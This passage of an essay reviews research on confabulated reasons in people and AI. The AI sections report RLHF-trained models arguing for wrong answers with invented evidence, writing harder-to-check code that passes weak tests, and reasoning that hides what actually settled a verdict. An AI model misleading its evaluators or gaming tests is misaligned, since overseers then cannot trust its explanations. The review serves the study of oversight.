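The swap shows only that he based this explanation on the photograph in his hand. He may still have had a reason for his original choice, perhaps the blonde woman's smile, and might have given it if he had noticed the swap. The swap also doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, on which confabulation is normal and anyone who thinks a report is truthful has to argue for it. The close match between the two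 sets of explanations fits that reading.

The result also fits a milder interpretation, in which people explain a choice by looking at the photograph and naming what they like about it. This would usually give the right answer, because whatever attracts them to a face now probably attracted them a few seconds earlier. It would give the wrong answer when someone has swapped the photographs, but the explanation would sound the same. On this view, people can often be right about their reasons without remembering them. Nisbett and Wilson thought much the same, except that they had people relying on a theory about people in general rather than on their own reactions.

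Some participants gave explanations that fitted the face they had originally chosen. One person held the photograph of a solemn woman and said they had picked her because she smiled. The smile must have come from the original choice, so people don't always base their explanations on whatever is in front of them. Johansson and colleagues call such explanations unquestionably truthful, which goes a little too far. The participant clearly remembered a smile, but only a comparison with the same woman not smiling could show that it influenced the choice. Other explanations, such as praise for a nice face, would have suited either photograph.

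### Weak preferences, silence and forgetting

Participants may have missed the swaps because they hardly cared which face they got. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried the trick on 180 supermarket shoppers comparing jams by taste and teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so an experimenter could swap the products by turning the jars over. Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps straight away. The total rose to about a third when the researchers added swaps that shoppers claimed afterwards to have noticed and swaps where they remarked only that the taste or smell had changed. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps.

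If weak preferences explained these results, people should have noticed more swaps between products they had rated very differently. They did for jam but not for tea. Half of the shoppers expected to take home the product they chose, which should have made them more careful. Yet they noticed about as many jam swaps as the others and far fewer tea swaps (20% against 46%). Indifference may explain some of the missed swaps, but the evidence is mixed. All of these choices were quick and had low stakes, though, and a manager would notice if someone other than the person they hired came to work.

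People may also notice something and say nothing. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 17% of the swaps as they happened. Twelve people reported at least one swap, and another twelve mentioned a problem when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any, bringing the total to 75%. Every participant had seen swapped faces, but the researchers told them that only some had, and 81% thought they were in that group.

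Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later answers may have been guesses. The 75% is also a share of people, so it isn't comparable with the original experiment's 26%, which is a share of swaps. But it suggests that some participants had doubts they didn't voice while explaining their choices. Someone who suspects a mistake may assume it was their own. Twelve people reported a swap when it happened, and seven of them later let another one pass without comment.

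Forgetting is another possible explanation. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, on a scale from 1 to 10. A computer then showed them their ratings and asked for reasons for ten of them, having moved three of those ten by three points. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes, or 41%, and missed the other 59%. (The paper's abstract gives 41% as the share they missed, but the detailed results show that it is the share they noticed.)

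The researchers later told participants that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the altered number only 3% of the time. They recalled the exact original 46% of the time, whether or not the computer had changed it, and were within one point of it for 85% of the altered ratings. They did a little worse on changes they had missed than on those they had noticed (43% against 52%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

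Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have judged the faces again instead of recalling their ratings. Either way, people who had just defended the wrong number could usually get close to the right one when they had reason to doubt what the computer showed them. They seem to have kept their original opinion without checking it against the one they were defending.

### Preferences after a swap

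People's preferences can change, at least for a while, when they defend a choice they never made. After the swaps, Taya and colleagues asked participants to rate the attractiveness of every face separately. For pairs where people had only made a choice, they rated the face they had originally chosen above the one they had rejected by an average of 0.68 standard deviations of their own ratings. The gap was 0.91 where they had also explained a real choice, and 0.38 where they had explained the swapped face as if they had chosen it. Explaining a choice seemed to move people towards whichever face they were defending, although even in the swapped pairs they still preferred, on average, the face they had first picked.

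The effect didn't last. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55. The experiment also doesn't show that giving reasons caused the shift. People who explained a choice saw one of the two faces again as they did so, and the extra exposure may have made that face more appealing. A group that saw the face again without explaining anything could have separated the effect of exposure from the effect of giving reasons.

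Other studies have shifted more important opinions. Sagana and colleagues cite a 2013 study that used choice blindness to change political attitudes and voting intentions, and work in which it changed moral attitudes. They suggest that people may persuade themselves by inventing arguments for a choice they believe they made. In their own experiment, the ratings people recalled drifted slightly towards the altered numbers, by about the same amount whether or not people had noticed the change. Noticing a false answer may therefore not fully protect people from its influence.

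These findings give some support to Cushman's claim that people adopt the stories they tell about their choices. The swaps also show that the results can be arbitrary, since the experimenter decided which face or opinion people defended. But a change in preference doesn't show that the stated reason has become an actual one. Taya and colleagues asked people to rate the same faces again, but they would have needed to show new faces to find out whether someone who had credited dark hair for their choice now cared about it.

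### Choices that people can explain

The evidence so far comes from experiments designed to mislead people or to influence them without their noticing. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) instead examined choices in which people could see everything they were supposed to weigh. Its five studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

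Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Choosers knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards they reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had actually mattered. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each option a value

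V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

and picks the option with the higher one. Each x is the option's score on an attribute, and each w is the weight that the person puts on it. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to them, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 is worth 0.555, so they pick the larger home. If they claimed afterwards that the kitchen had mattered most, their other choices would soon contradict them. Because the attributes varied from one choice to the next, the fitted weights estimate how much a change in each attribute would affect the person's decisions. They are therefore a measure of actual reasons.

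Many people simplify this calculation. They may use only one attribute, weight several attributes equally, or count the attributes on which each option is better, ignoring by how much. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts and found that only 40% of people used the full calculation. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, and so probably underestimated how well people knew their own weights.

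The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights. They ran the home-rental study twice, first with the same choices for everyone and then with a new set for each person.

| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, all choosers | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
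| Each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers' reports about the choosers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people in the home-rental studies used a single attribute, and most of them got a perfect score just by naming it. In the film study, only 15% used a single attribute, and accuracy was lower. But the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left out the single-attribute users, so most of the others also had a fairly good idea of their weights. They were less sure how they had combined them, although they identified the right method two to three times as often as they would have by guessing.

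Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation in the home-rental studies. The average prediction was 0.44, and nobody guessed higher than 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average prediction of 0.32.

The observers provided the comparison Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw every choice one chooser had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The choosers had no bonus for accuracy but were still more accurate. For homes, their reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films about five times as much. So the choosers were not relying only on common knowledge or on what anyone could infer from the choices.

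The results offer little support for the possibility that choosers had other information that observers lacked, such as memories of homes they had rented. Choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. Morris and colleagues suggest a more decisive test, which would use subtle visual cues to change people's weights and see whether they report the change.

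### Which reports to believe

Morris and colleagues' results are consistent with the stockings experiment because the two studies asked about different influences. Morris and colleagues put the two homes in random order, so any tendency to choose the home on the left would have been noise in their model, and they didn't ask participants about it. A participant could have described all nine weights perfectly and still been as unaware of the effect of position as the shoppers were.

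People therefore seem most likely to know their reasons when they choose repeatedly between options with clearly labelled attributes. They can see from the labels what might matter, and repetition gives them a chance to settle on a rule and notice that they are following it. Researchers also need many choices to estimate how much weight one person gives each attribute. Nisbett and Wilson expected some accuracy in such cases. They thought that university admissions officers and car mechanics could report their reasons fairly well because they are trained in what to look for, and they noted that the weights reported by clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had matched their actual judgments to some extent. Morris and colleagues show that people can also know things about their own choices that don't come from common rules.

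People's explanations of their choices are least reliable when they don't notice an influence or think it too trivial to matter, such as an item's position in a row. Explanations of one-off choices are even less reliable because the person has no pattern to learn from. Delay probably reduces reliability further. Nisbett and Wilson usually questioned people within minutes or even seconds, and expected explanations to become more stereotyped as people forgot the details.

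A recruiter who has scored hundreds of applications for experience, qualifications and references may know quite accurately how she weighs each criterion and still not notice that a candidate's name influences her. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to social choices, where people may prefer not to know about or admit to their biases. Researchers have since tested language models too, comparing their reported weights with the weights fitted to their choices.

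## Experiments on people who must justify their decisions

The shoppers who praised one of four identical pairs of stockings had no stake in their explanations and didn't know beforehand that they would be asked for them. Judges and hiring managers usually know in advance that someone will ask for their reasons and may object to them, which psychologists call accountability. Psychologists study it by telling some participants, before they decide, that they will have to justify their decisions. These are the closest human experiments to training a model on how well it defends its decisions.

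### Who is listening, and when

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their answers to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters told some of this second group that their partner was liberal, some that their partner was conservative, and the rest nothing about their partner's views.

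Everyone also listed their thoughts on each issue, some before marking their position on a set of rating scales and others afterwards. Two scorers rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed would get a 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserved the death penalty but worried about executing an innocent person would get a 3.

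| Partner | Complexity, thoughts listed first | Complexity, position marked first | Liberalism (1–7), thoughts listed first | Liberalism (1–7), position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People's thinking was most complex when they listed their thoughts first and didn't know what their partner believed. Tetlock and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism, because people who can't predict the objections have to consider several. Their average complexity score was only 2.05, about halfway between a one-sided view and one that weighs two considerations.

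Expecting the same conversation had the opposite effect on people who had already marked their position. Their thoughts were simpler than those of the anonymous participants, and they seem to have mostly looked for support for what they had just said. Committing to a position didn't have this effect by itself, since the anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they marked their position before or after.

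People who knew their partner's politics shifted their positions towards their partner's, but only if they listed their thoughts before stating those positions. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic, in which case the order shouldn't have mattered. Instead, people seem to have persuaded themselves. Those expecting a liberal partner listed more liberal thoughts than the anonymous participants (2.00 per issue against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). When the researchers controlled for these thoughts, the shift shrank but didn't disappear.

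This kind of conformity is hard to classify as honest or dishonest. Suppose a woman who expects a conservative partner thinks about deterrence and then says she supports the death penalty. Deterrence may well be an actual reason for her position. But she would have thought about something else if she had expected a liberal, so her partner's politics are also an actual reason, though they would not appear in any list of arguments about the death penalty. Much the same problem arises when a hiring model reads a forbidden note and then writes three paragraphs about a career gap.

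### Options that are easy to defend

An audience can also affect people's choices when they don't know what it prefers, because some options are easier to justify. Suppose a couple are choosing between a large flat and a flat close to work, and an agent shows them a third that is as far from work as the large one but smaller. Nobody would take the third flat, and the couple learn nothing about the other two from seeing it. But they can now justify choosing the large flat by saying that it is plainly better than the third.

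Marketing researchers call the resulting pull towards the large flat the attraction effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that it tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Products also gained buyers when a change in the range made them the middle option.

The couple would probably say they chose the flat for its size, which is a good reason. They are unlikely to mention the inferior flat, although they might have chosen differently without it. So the need to justify the decision changed it and also made the stated reasons differ from the actual ones. A hiring panel could make the same mistake by favouring whichever of two strong candidates happens to outclass a weak third.

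### Scoring the reasoning or the result

An employer can judge people on how they reached their decisions or on how the decisions turned out. Many psychologists preferred the first approach because experiments had suggested that pressure for results makes people think less carefully and stick with failing projects. Most of those experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks with known best practices. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament had 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015.

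Participants gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could update both. All had the same forecasting training. The researchers scored one group only on accuracy and told another that the quality of its explanations would count but its accuracy wouldn't. They scored a "hybrid" group on accuracy and explanation quality, weighted equally.

Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful each justification was and how well it applied the training. The other half rewarded habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as forecasting more often on each question and including more links. The raters didn't see the probability that each justification was meant to support. A forecaster who wrote an excellent analysis but picked a number by instinct could therefore have received the same rating as one who based the number on the analysis.

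Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. A 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the group judged on process 0.330. The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew during the tournament.

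People who weren't accountable for anything did worse still, scoring 0.411, compared with 0.282 for a comparable group judged on accuracy. However, the researchers recruited the unaccountable forecasters separately, didn't assign them at random and gave them no training. The lack of training probably wasn't the cause, because untrained people judged on accuracy scored 0.269. But we still can't safely attribute the difference between 0.411 and 0.330 to having to explain oneself.

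The process group was better at sharing knowledge. Forecasters outside the experiment read the justifications and sometimes revised their own forecasts, and they gained more from the process group's writing than from the outcome group's. Some of this advantage may come from volume, because the measure also counted how many justifications people wrote. Even so, the reward produced informative explanations, although the process group forecast less accurately than the outcome group, whose members were free to ignore how their reasoning looked.

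Chang and colleagues concede that different guidelines, or quicker feedback, might have helped the process group. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, had already described how each approach goes wrong. Following process rules can become a ritual, with analysts trying to convince superiors of their rigour instead of trying to understand the world. Rewarding results encourages people to manipulate them. Managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid for services they hadn't yet received.

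The tournament's organisers welcomed any method that led to an accurate forecast, so they lost nothing by ignoring how people arrived at their numbers. There was no equivalent of the hiring manager's forbidden note.

### Judges and their written opinions

Judges have to justify their rulings in writing, and the written opinion is supposed to keep them to the law. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a general's appeal against his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes or any substantial contribution was enough.

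The researchers randomly assigned each judge an earlier decision and a defendant. The decision favoured either the prosecution or the defence, and was not binding. The defendant was either a Serb nationalist who mocked the tribunal and had no regrets, or a Croat who deplored the bloodshed and had joined a reconciliation commission after the war. A judge may consider remorse when setting a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime.

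The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but didn't mention the defendant's character.

If the groups were equal in size, the 45-point gap amounts to about seven judges out of sixteen, so the estimate is very imprecise. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans. The gap between the defendants fell to nine points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Without the American judges, it would be roughly five points.

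In a preregistered experiment reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) then gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their rulings. The 2016 figure therefore looks too high, at least for ordinary cases.

The weak effect of precedent has held up better. In the countries outside the United States, Spamann and colleagues added a third precedent, the tribunal's real decision on the same facts under different names, which had overturned the conviction. Judges who read it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent most favourable to the prosecution. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was eleven points. Both differences were within the range of chance. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced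 the decisions in their accident case. A citation in these opinions was therefore a poor guide to whether the cited decision had changed the result. That may be true only of close or unfamiliar questions, since lower courts plainly follow clear rulings from higher courts.

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent significantly influenced Chinese judges, although they rarely mentioned it when they gave their reasons. The judges usually opened the earlier case before the statute and spent longer reading it. Most lawyers would consider precedent a respectable influence, but Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their rulings.

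The American judges cited precedents that had no detectable effect on their rulings, and the Chinese judges followed precedents without citing them. In both countries, the opinions fit the local rules about acceptable reasons better than they fit the causes of the decisions. Writers may leave out an influence simply because they aren't supposed to mention it, even if it isn't shameful.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the war crimes appeal. The students' decisions followed the precedent and not their sympathies, while the judges' did the reverse. Experience may make judges better at finding a legal route to the result they want, but they also differ from students in age and in much else. Results from experiments on students, which are common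 in psychology, may therefore not apply to people who justify decisions for a living.

### Writing the reasons first

Those judges could make up their minds before writing anything. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether the order matters. Serving Chinese judges decided a case after some had received information designed to make them dislike the defendant. The dislike influenced judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding significantly less than it influenced those who decided straight away.

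In another of Liu's experiments, making judges wait and deliberate had a similar effect. Writing may therefore help mainly because it takes time, in which case a judge who spent the same time thinking would do as well. In Liu's final experiment, judges left the writing to someone else, as many judges do when clerks draft their opinions, and this reinforced their biases. One possible explanation, based on Kunda's theory, is that judges who delegate the writing never have to find out whether there is a case for the ruling they want. If that is right, a company should be wary of using one model to decide and another to write the explanation.

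Writing first doesn't guarantee that a bias disappears, and legal training gives judges many ways to accommodate it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, again found that facts outside the law swayed Chinese judges, who used a range of legal techniques to defend the results. A judge who dislikes a defendant might, for example, read a statute broadly or find a witness less credible. A court of appeal would find it hard to object to any one of these steps because each is a normal part of judging.

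Having to give reasons can also change which considerations affect a decision. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on cases in which the legal rule and the fair result conflict. Suppose a tenant misses a strict deadline because she is in hospital, and under the rule she loses her home. A judge can apply the rule or find a way around it. According to a Bar-Ilan University summary of Katz's research, judges who provide written justifications tend to take the more formalist approach and apply the rule.

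If the deadline then decides the case, the stated reason is genuine. But the decision may be worse, as with the cockroach-shaped chocolate, because "she missed the deadline" is easier to defend in writing than a sense that the eviction is unjust. People who think judges should apply the rules as written will see the same result as an improvement.

Restricting the arguments that judges may use can reduce bias too. In two experiments, Katz (2026), *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, asked 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners to interpret a law by its plain meaning, by the legislature's intention or by policy considerations. Sympathy for one side swayed them less when they had to follow the plain meaning. Appealing to intention or policy presumably leaves more room to argue for the side one likes. But Katz found that the instruction didn't work by making the rule seem clearer or the decision more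 predictable, so the mechanism is still uncertain.

### Changing the motive or the excuse

American trial lawyers can remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that they may not remove a juror because of race. If a removal looks racially motivated, the lawyer must offer a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The procedure is based on the assumption that having to give reasons will expose lawyers who acted on race.

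In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) asked college students, advanced law students and practising attorneys to decide which of two prospective jurors to remove. One juror knew about police misconduct and the other was sceptical of statistics, and a prosecutor might reasonably object to either. The experimenters varied which juror was Black. Race influenced whom participants removed, but they rarely mentioned it. As their main reason, 96% gave either the one juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the other's scepticism about statistics.

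A judge could not have detected the influence of race from these participants' explanations, because each one described a real drawback of the juror. Bennett (2013), a federal judge, criticises the procedure for making jury selection falsely appear racially neutral. Sommers and Norton could detect the effect only because they changed the jurors' race and kept everything else in the files the same.

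Researchers can also keep the suspected motive constant and change the excuse. In *Avoidance of the Handicapped*, Snyder, Kleck and colleagues (1979) had people choose between two places to watch a film, one of which already had a visibly disabled person sitting there. When both places showed the same film, choosing the other seat looked like avoidance. When the films differed, people could say they preferred the other film, and they avoided the disabled person more often.

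The experimenters switched the films between the two places, so taste in films can't explain the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer a comedy and 40% prefer a drama. If the disabled person sits by each film in half of the sessions, taste alone would lead (60 + 40)/2 = 50% of people to sit with the disabled person. A share well below 50% means something else influenced the choice, even if everyone sincerely says they preferred the film they chose.

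In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) applied the same logic to hiring. Participants chose between a man and a woman for a stereotypically male job. One candidate had more education and the other more experience, and the researchers varied which was which. Participants tended to favour the man in both versions and to attach more importance to whichever qualification he had. People who really cared most about education would have chosen the woman whenever she was better educated.

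Like the detergent experiment, these studies compare groups, so they can't show which participants the bias influenced. They also don't show whether those participants knew about the bias. The man's degree may have made education seem more important to them, in which case the bias changed their standard before they made a choice.

A possible remedy is to fix the standard before anyone knows whom it favours. In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), evaluators no longer discriminated between a male and a female candidate for police chief when they committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidates' gender. People who commit first can't tailor their criteria to the candidate they prefer, as they can when they write an explanation afterwards.

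### When a demand for reasons helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, values accuracy, and cares more about how people decide than what they decide.

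But more thought doesn't always improve judgment. Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment in which accountable people were more easily distracted by information of little diagnostic value. People who expect questions about a file may be distracted this way because they feel obliged to use everything in it.

The evidence on timing is fairly consistent. Liu's judges were less biased when they wrote their reasons before deciding, and participants in the 1989 experiment were more self-critical when they listed their thoughts before taking a position. But those participants also adapted their thoughts to a partner whose politics they knew. Making a hiring model write its reasons before its recommendation would therefore not be enough if the model could infer what the reviewer wanted to read.

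Reward training makes it very likely that a model will learn what its reviewers prefer. A person in an experiment can go an hour without knowing the audience's views, but a model receives thousands of scores, each of which reveals something about the reviewer's taste. Even the forecasters judged on process received monthly feedback and examples of highly rated explanations. The company could make reviewers' preferences harder to learn by using reviewers who disagree with one another or by changing them often. The human experiments only show how people respond to not knowing their audience's views, so they don't establish whether this would produce anything like self-criticism in a model.

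The advice to judge the process is hard to follow because evaluators may see only an account of it. In the forecasting tournament, the raters saw each person's written reasoning but none of the forecasts. A trial judge who asks a prosecutor why he removed a juror also hears only an account of the decision. If the prosecutor says that the juror distrusts statistics, that explanation sounds equally reasonable whether or not the prosecutor would have removed a white juror who gave the same answer.

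## Whether human and AI judges can tell actual reasons from good ones

The people and models that score a language model's explanations usually have little to go on except the explanations themselves, like the trial judge listening to the prosecutor. So what a model can learn from being rewarded for its justifications depends on what the judges can notice.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward model that imitates people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this improved a model's answers or only made them more convincing. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a setup meant to imitate how people tend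 to check code. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

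Training barely made the outputs more correct. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and ended up arguing for the other. Afterwards, it made consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence, including economic statistics that convinced one evaluator. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote, which faulty programs often passed.

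In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't check an argument against it. The model being trained was given a version cut so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Its arguments were about the story, but the letter seems to have determined its answers, much as position determined which stockings people chose. A judge could notice this only by comparing many answers, because it doesn't show in a single argument.

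Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but not all of it. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen defended the design by arguing that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

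The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though they show what can happen when a judge rewards arguments without seeing the evidence. But even the corrected experiment measured only whether the answers were right. A judge who has the passage can confirm that a quotation is real and supports the answer, but still not know whether it influenced the model's choice.

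### Finding the steps that mattered

Reading a model's chain of thought helps a judge who can tell which parts of it affected the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a related ability. They took two models' reasoning about school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the removed one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. People were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

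In a problem about a runner, the model noted early on that each sprint was 60 metres and repeated this a few sentences later. The second mention changed when the researchers removed a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though a reader would naturally assume that it depended on the first mention. The model presumably didn't need the first mention because the distance was also in the question.

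This example also shows a limit of the test. The models solved all the problems, and removing a remark may change the next sentence without affecting the answer. People might be better at finding the steps that the answer itself depended on.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured that kind of dependence and tested whether AI judges could detect it. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

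importance = P(same answer | reasoning including the step) − P(same answer | reasoning before the step)

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two sentences look equally important on the page. The first made no difference. After the second, the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

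Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were confident that it had shifted the probability by more than ten points and that the shift lasted. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test qualified. They asked four models from Alibaba's Qwen family to rate each step's importance from the text, and also trained versions of the same models for the task. They scored each judge on how well it ranked consequential steps above the others. A perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because 50 reruns give a noisy estimate of a step's importance.

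| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 |
| Best judge without special training | 0.065 |
| Trained judges, solutions with a correct answer | 0.065–0.10 |
| Trained judges, solutions with a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 |
| Best possible score, given the noise | about 0.6 |

When the trained judges picked out the top 0.5% of steps, 55–60% of their picks were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with only 8–16% in correct ones. They may have done better on wrong solutions partly because the consequential step was often the one in which the model stated its answer, which is easy to guess.

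On this definition, a calculation that every solution needs has no importance if the model was certain to do it anyway. A judge who flags it loses points despite understanding the logic of the solution. The main test also used a small model on maths problems, and none of the judges was among the strongest models of 2026. Untrained judges improved with size, so a current model might do better. But trained judges barely improved with size, which suggests that the text contains only limited information about which steps matter.

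Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 online posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. Adding a remark that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong raised the share of answers agreeing with the expert from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In one response, the model went back and forth for several paragraphs about a man who had insulted a colleague, but reruns from any point in its reasoning almost always gave the same verdict. The model mentioned the expert near the end, so a judge checking only for disclosure would have been satisfied without learning that the remark had probably settled the verdict before the reasoning began.

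### Raters who defend the wrong answer

Reward models learn from the choices of human raters, so a company might ask raters to explain their choices as a check on quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether such explanations would reveal a mix-up, using the method from the choice-blindness experiments with photographs. Fifty online raters each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu then presented the rejected response as the one the rater had selected and asked why it was better. Raters pointed out the mistake in only 18 of the 200 explanations (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected.

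The other 182 explanations, which make up the 91% in Wu's headline result, were of three kinds:

- In 69 (34.5%), the rater described the response they had really chosen, although the other one was on the screen. One praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original choice. Wu calls this recall.
- In 42 (21%), the rater described the swapped response. One had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.
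- In 71 (35.5%), the explanation was too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response. I like it".

Only the second group clearly gave reasons that can't have produced the choice. Of the 111 explanations that Wu could match to a response, 62% matched the original. These raters may have remembered their actual reasons, or written from memory without rereading the page. Only changing a feature they cited could show whether it had influenced the choice, as with the smile in the photograph experiment. Some raters also kept quiet about their doubts, since nine who hadn't objected to any swap at the time described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

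Wu argues that raters who suspect a swap but say nothing do as much harm as raters who don't notice it, because a platform records only the label. But the experimenter made these swaps after the raters had chosen, when an ordinary platform would already have saved the right label. A missed swap therefore means that if a label were reversed, the rater's explanation would probably not reveal the error, but it doesn't mean that the training data is wrong. The sample was small, and the page showed only one response, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view. Wu also used language models to classify the explanations, with manual checks of which response each one described.

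### AI judges and their earlier verdicts

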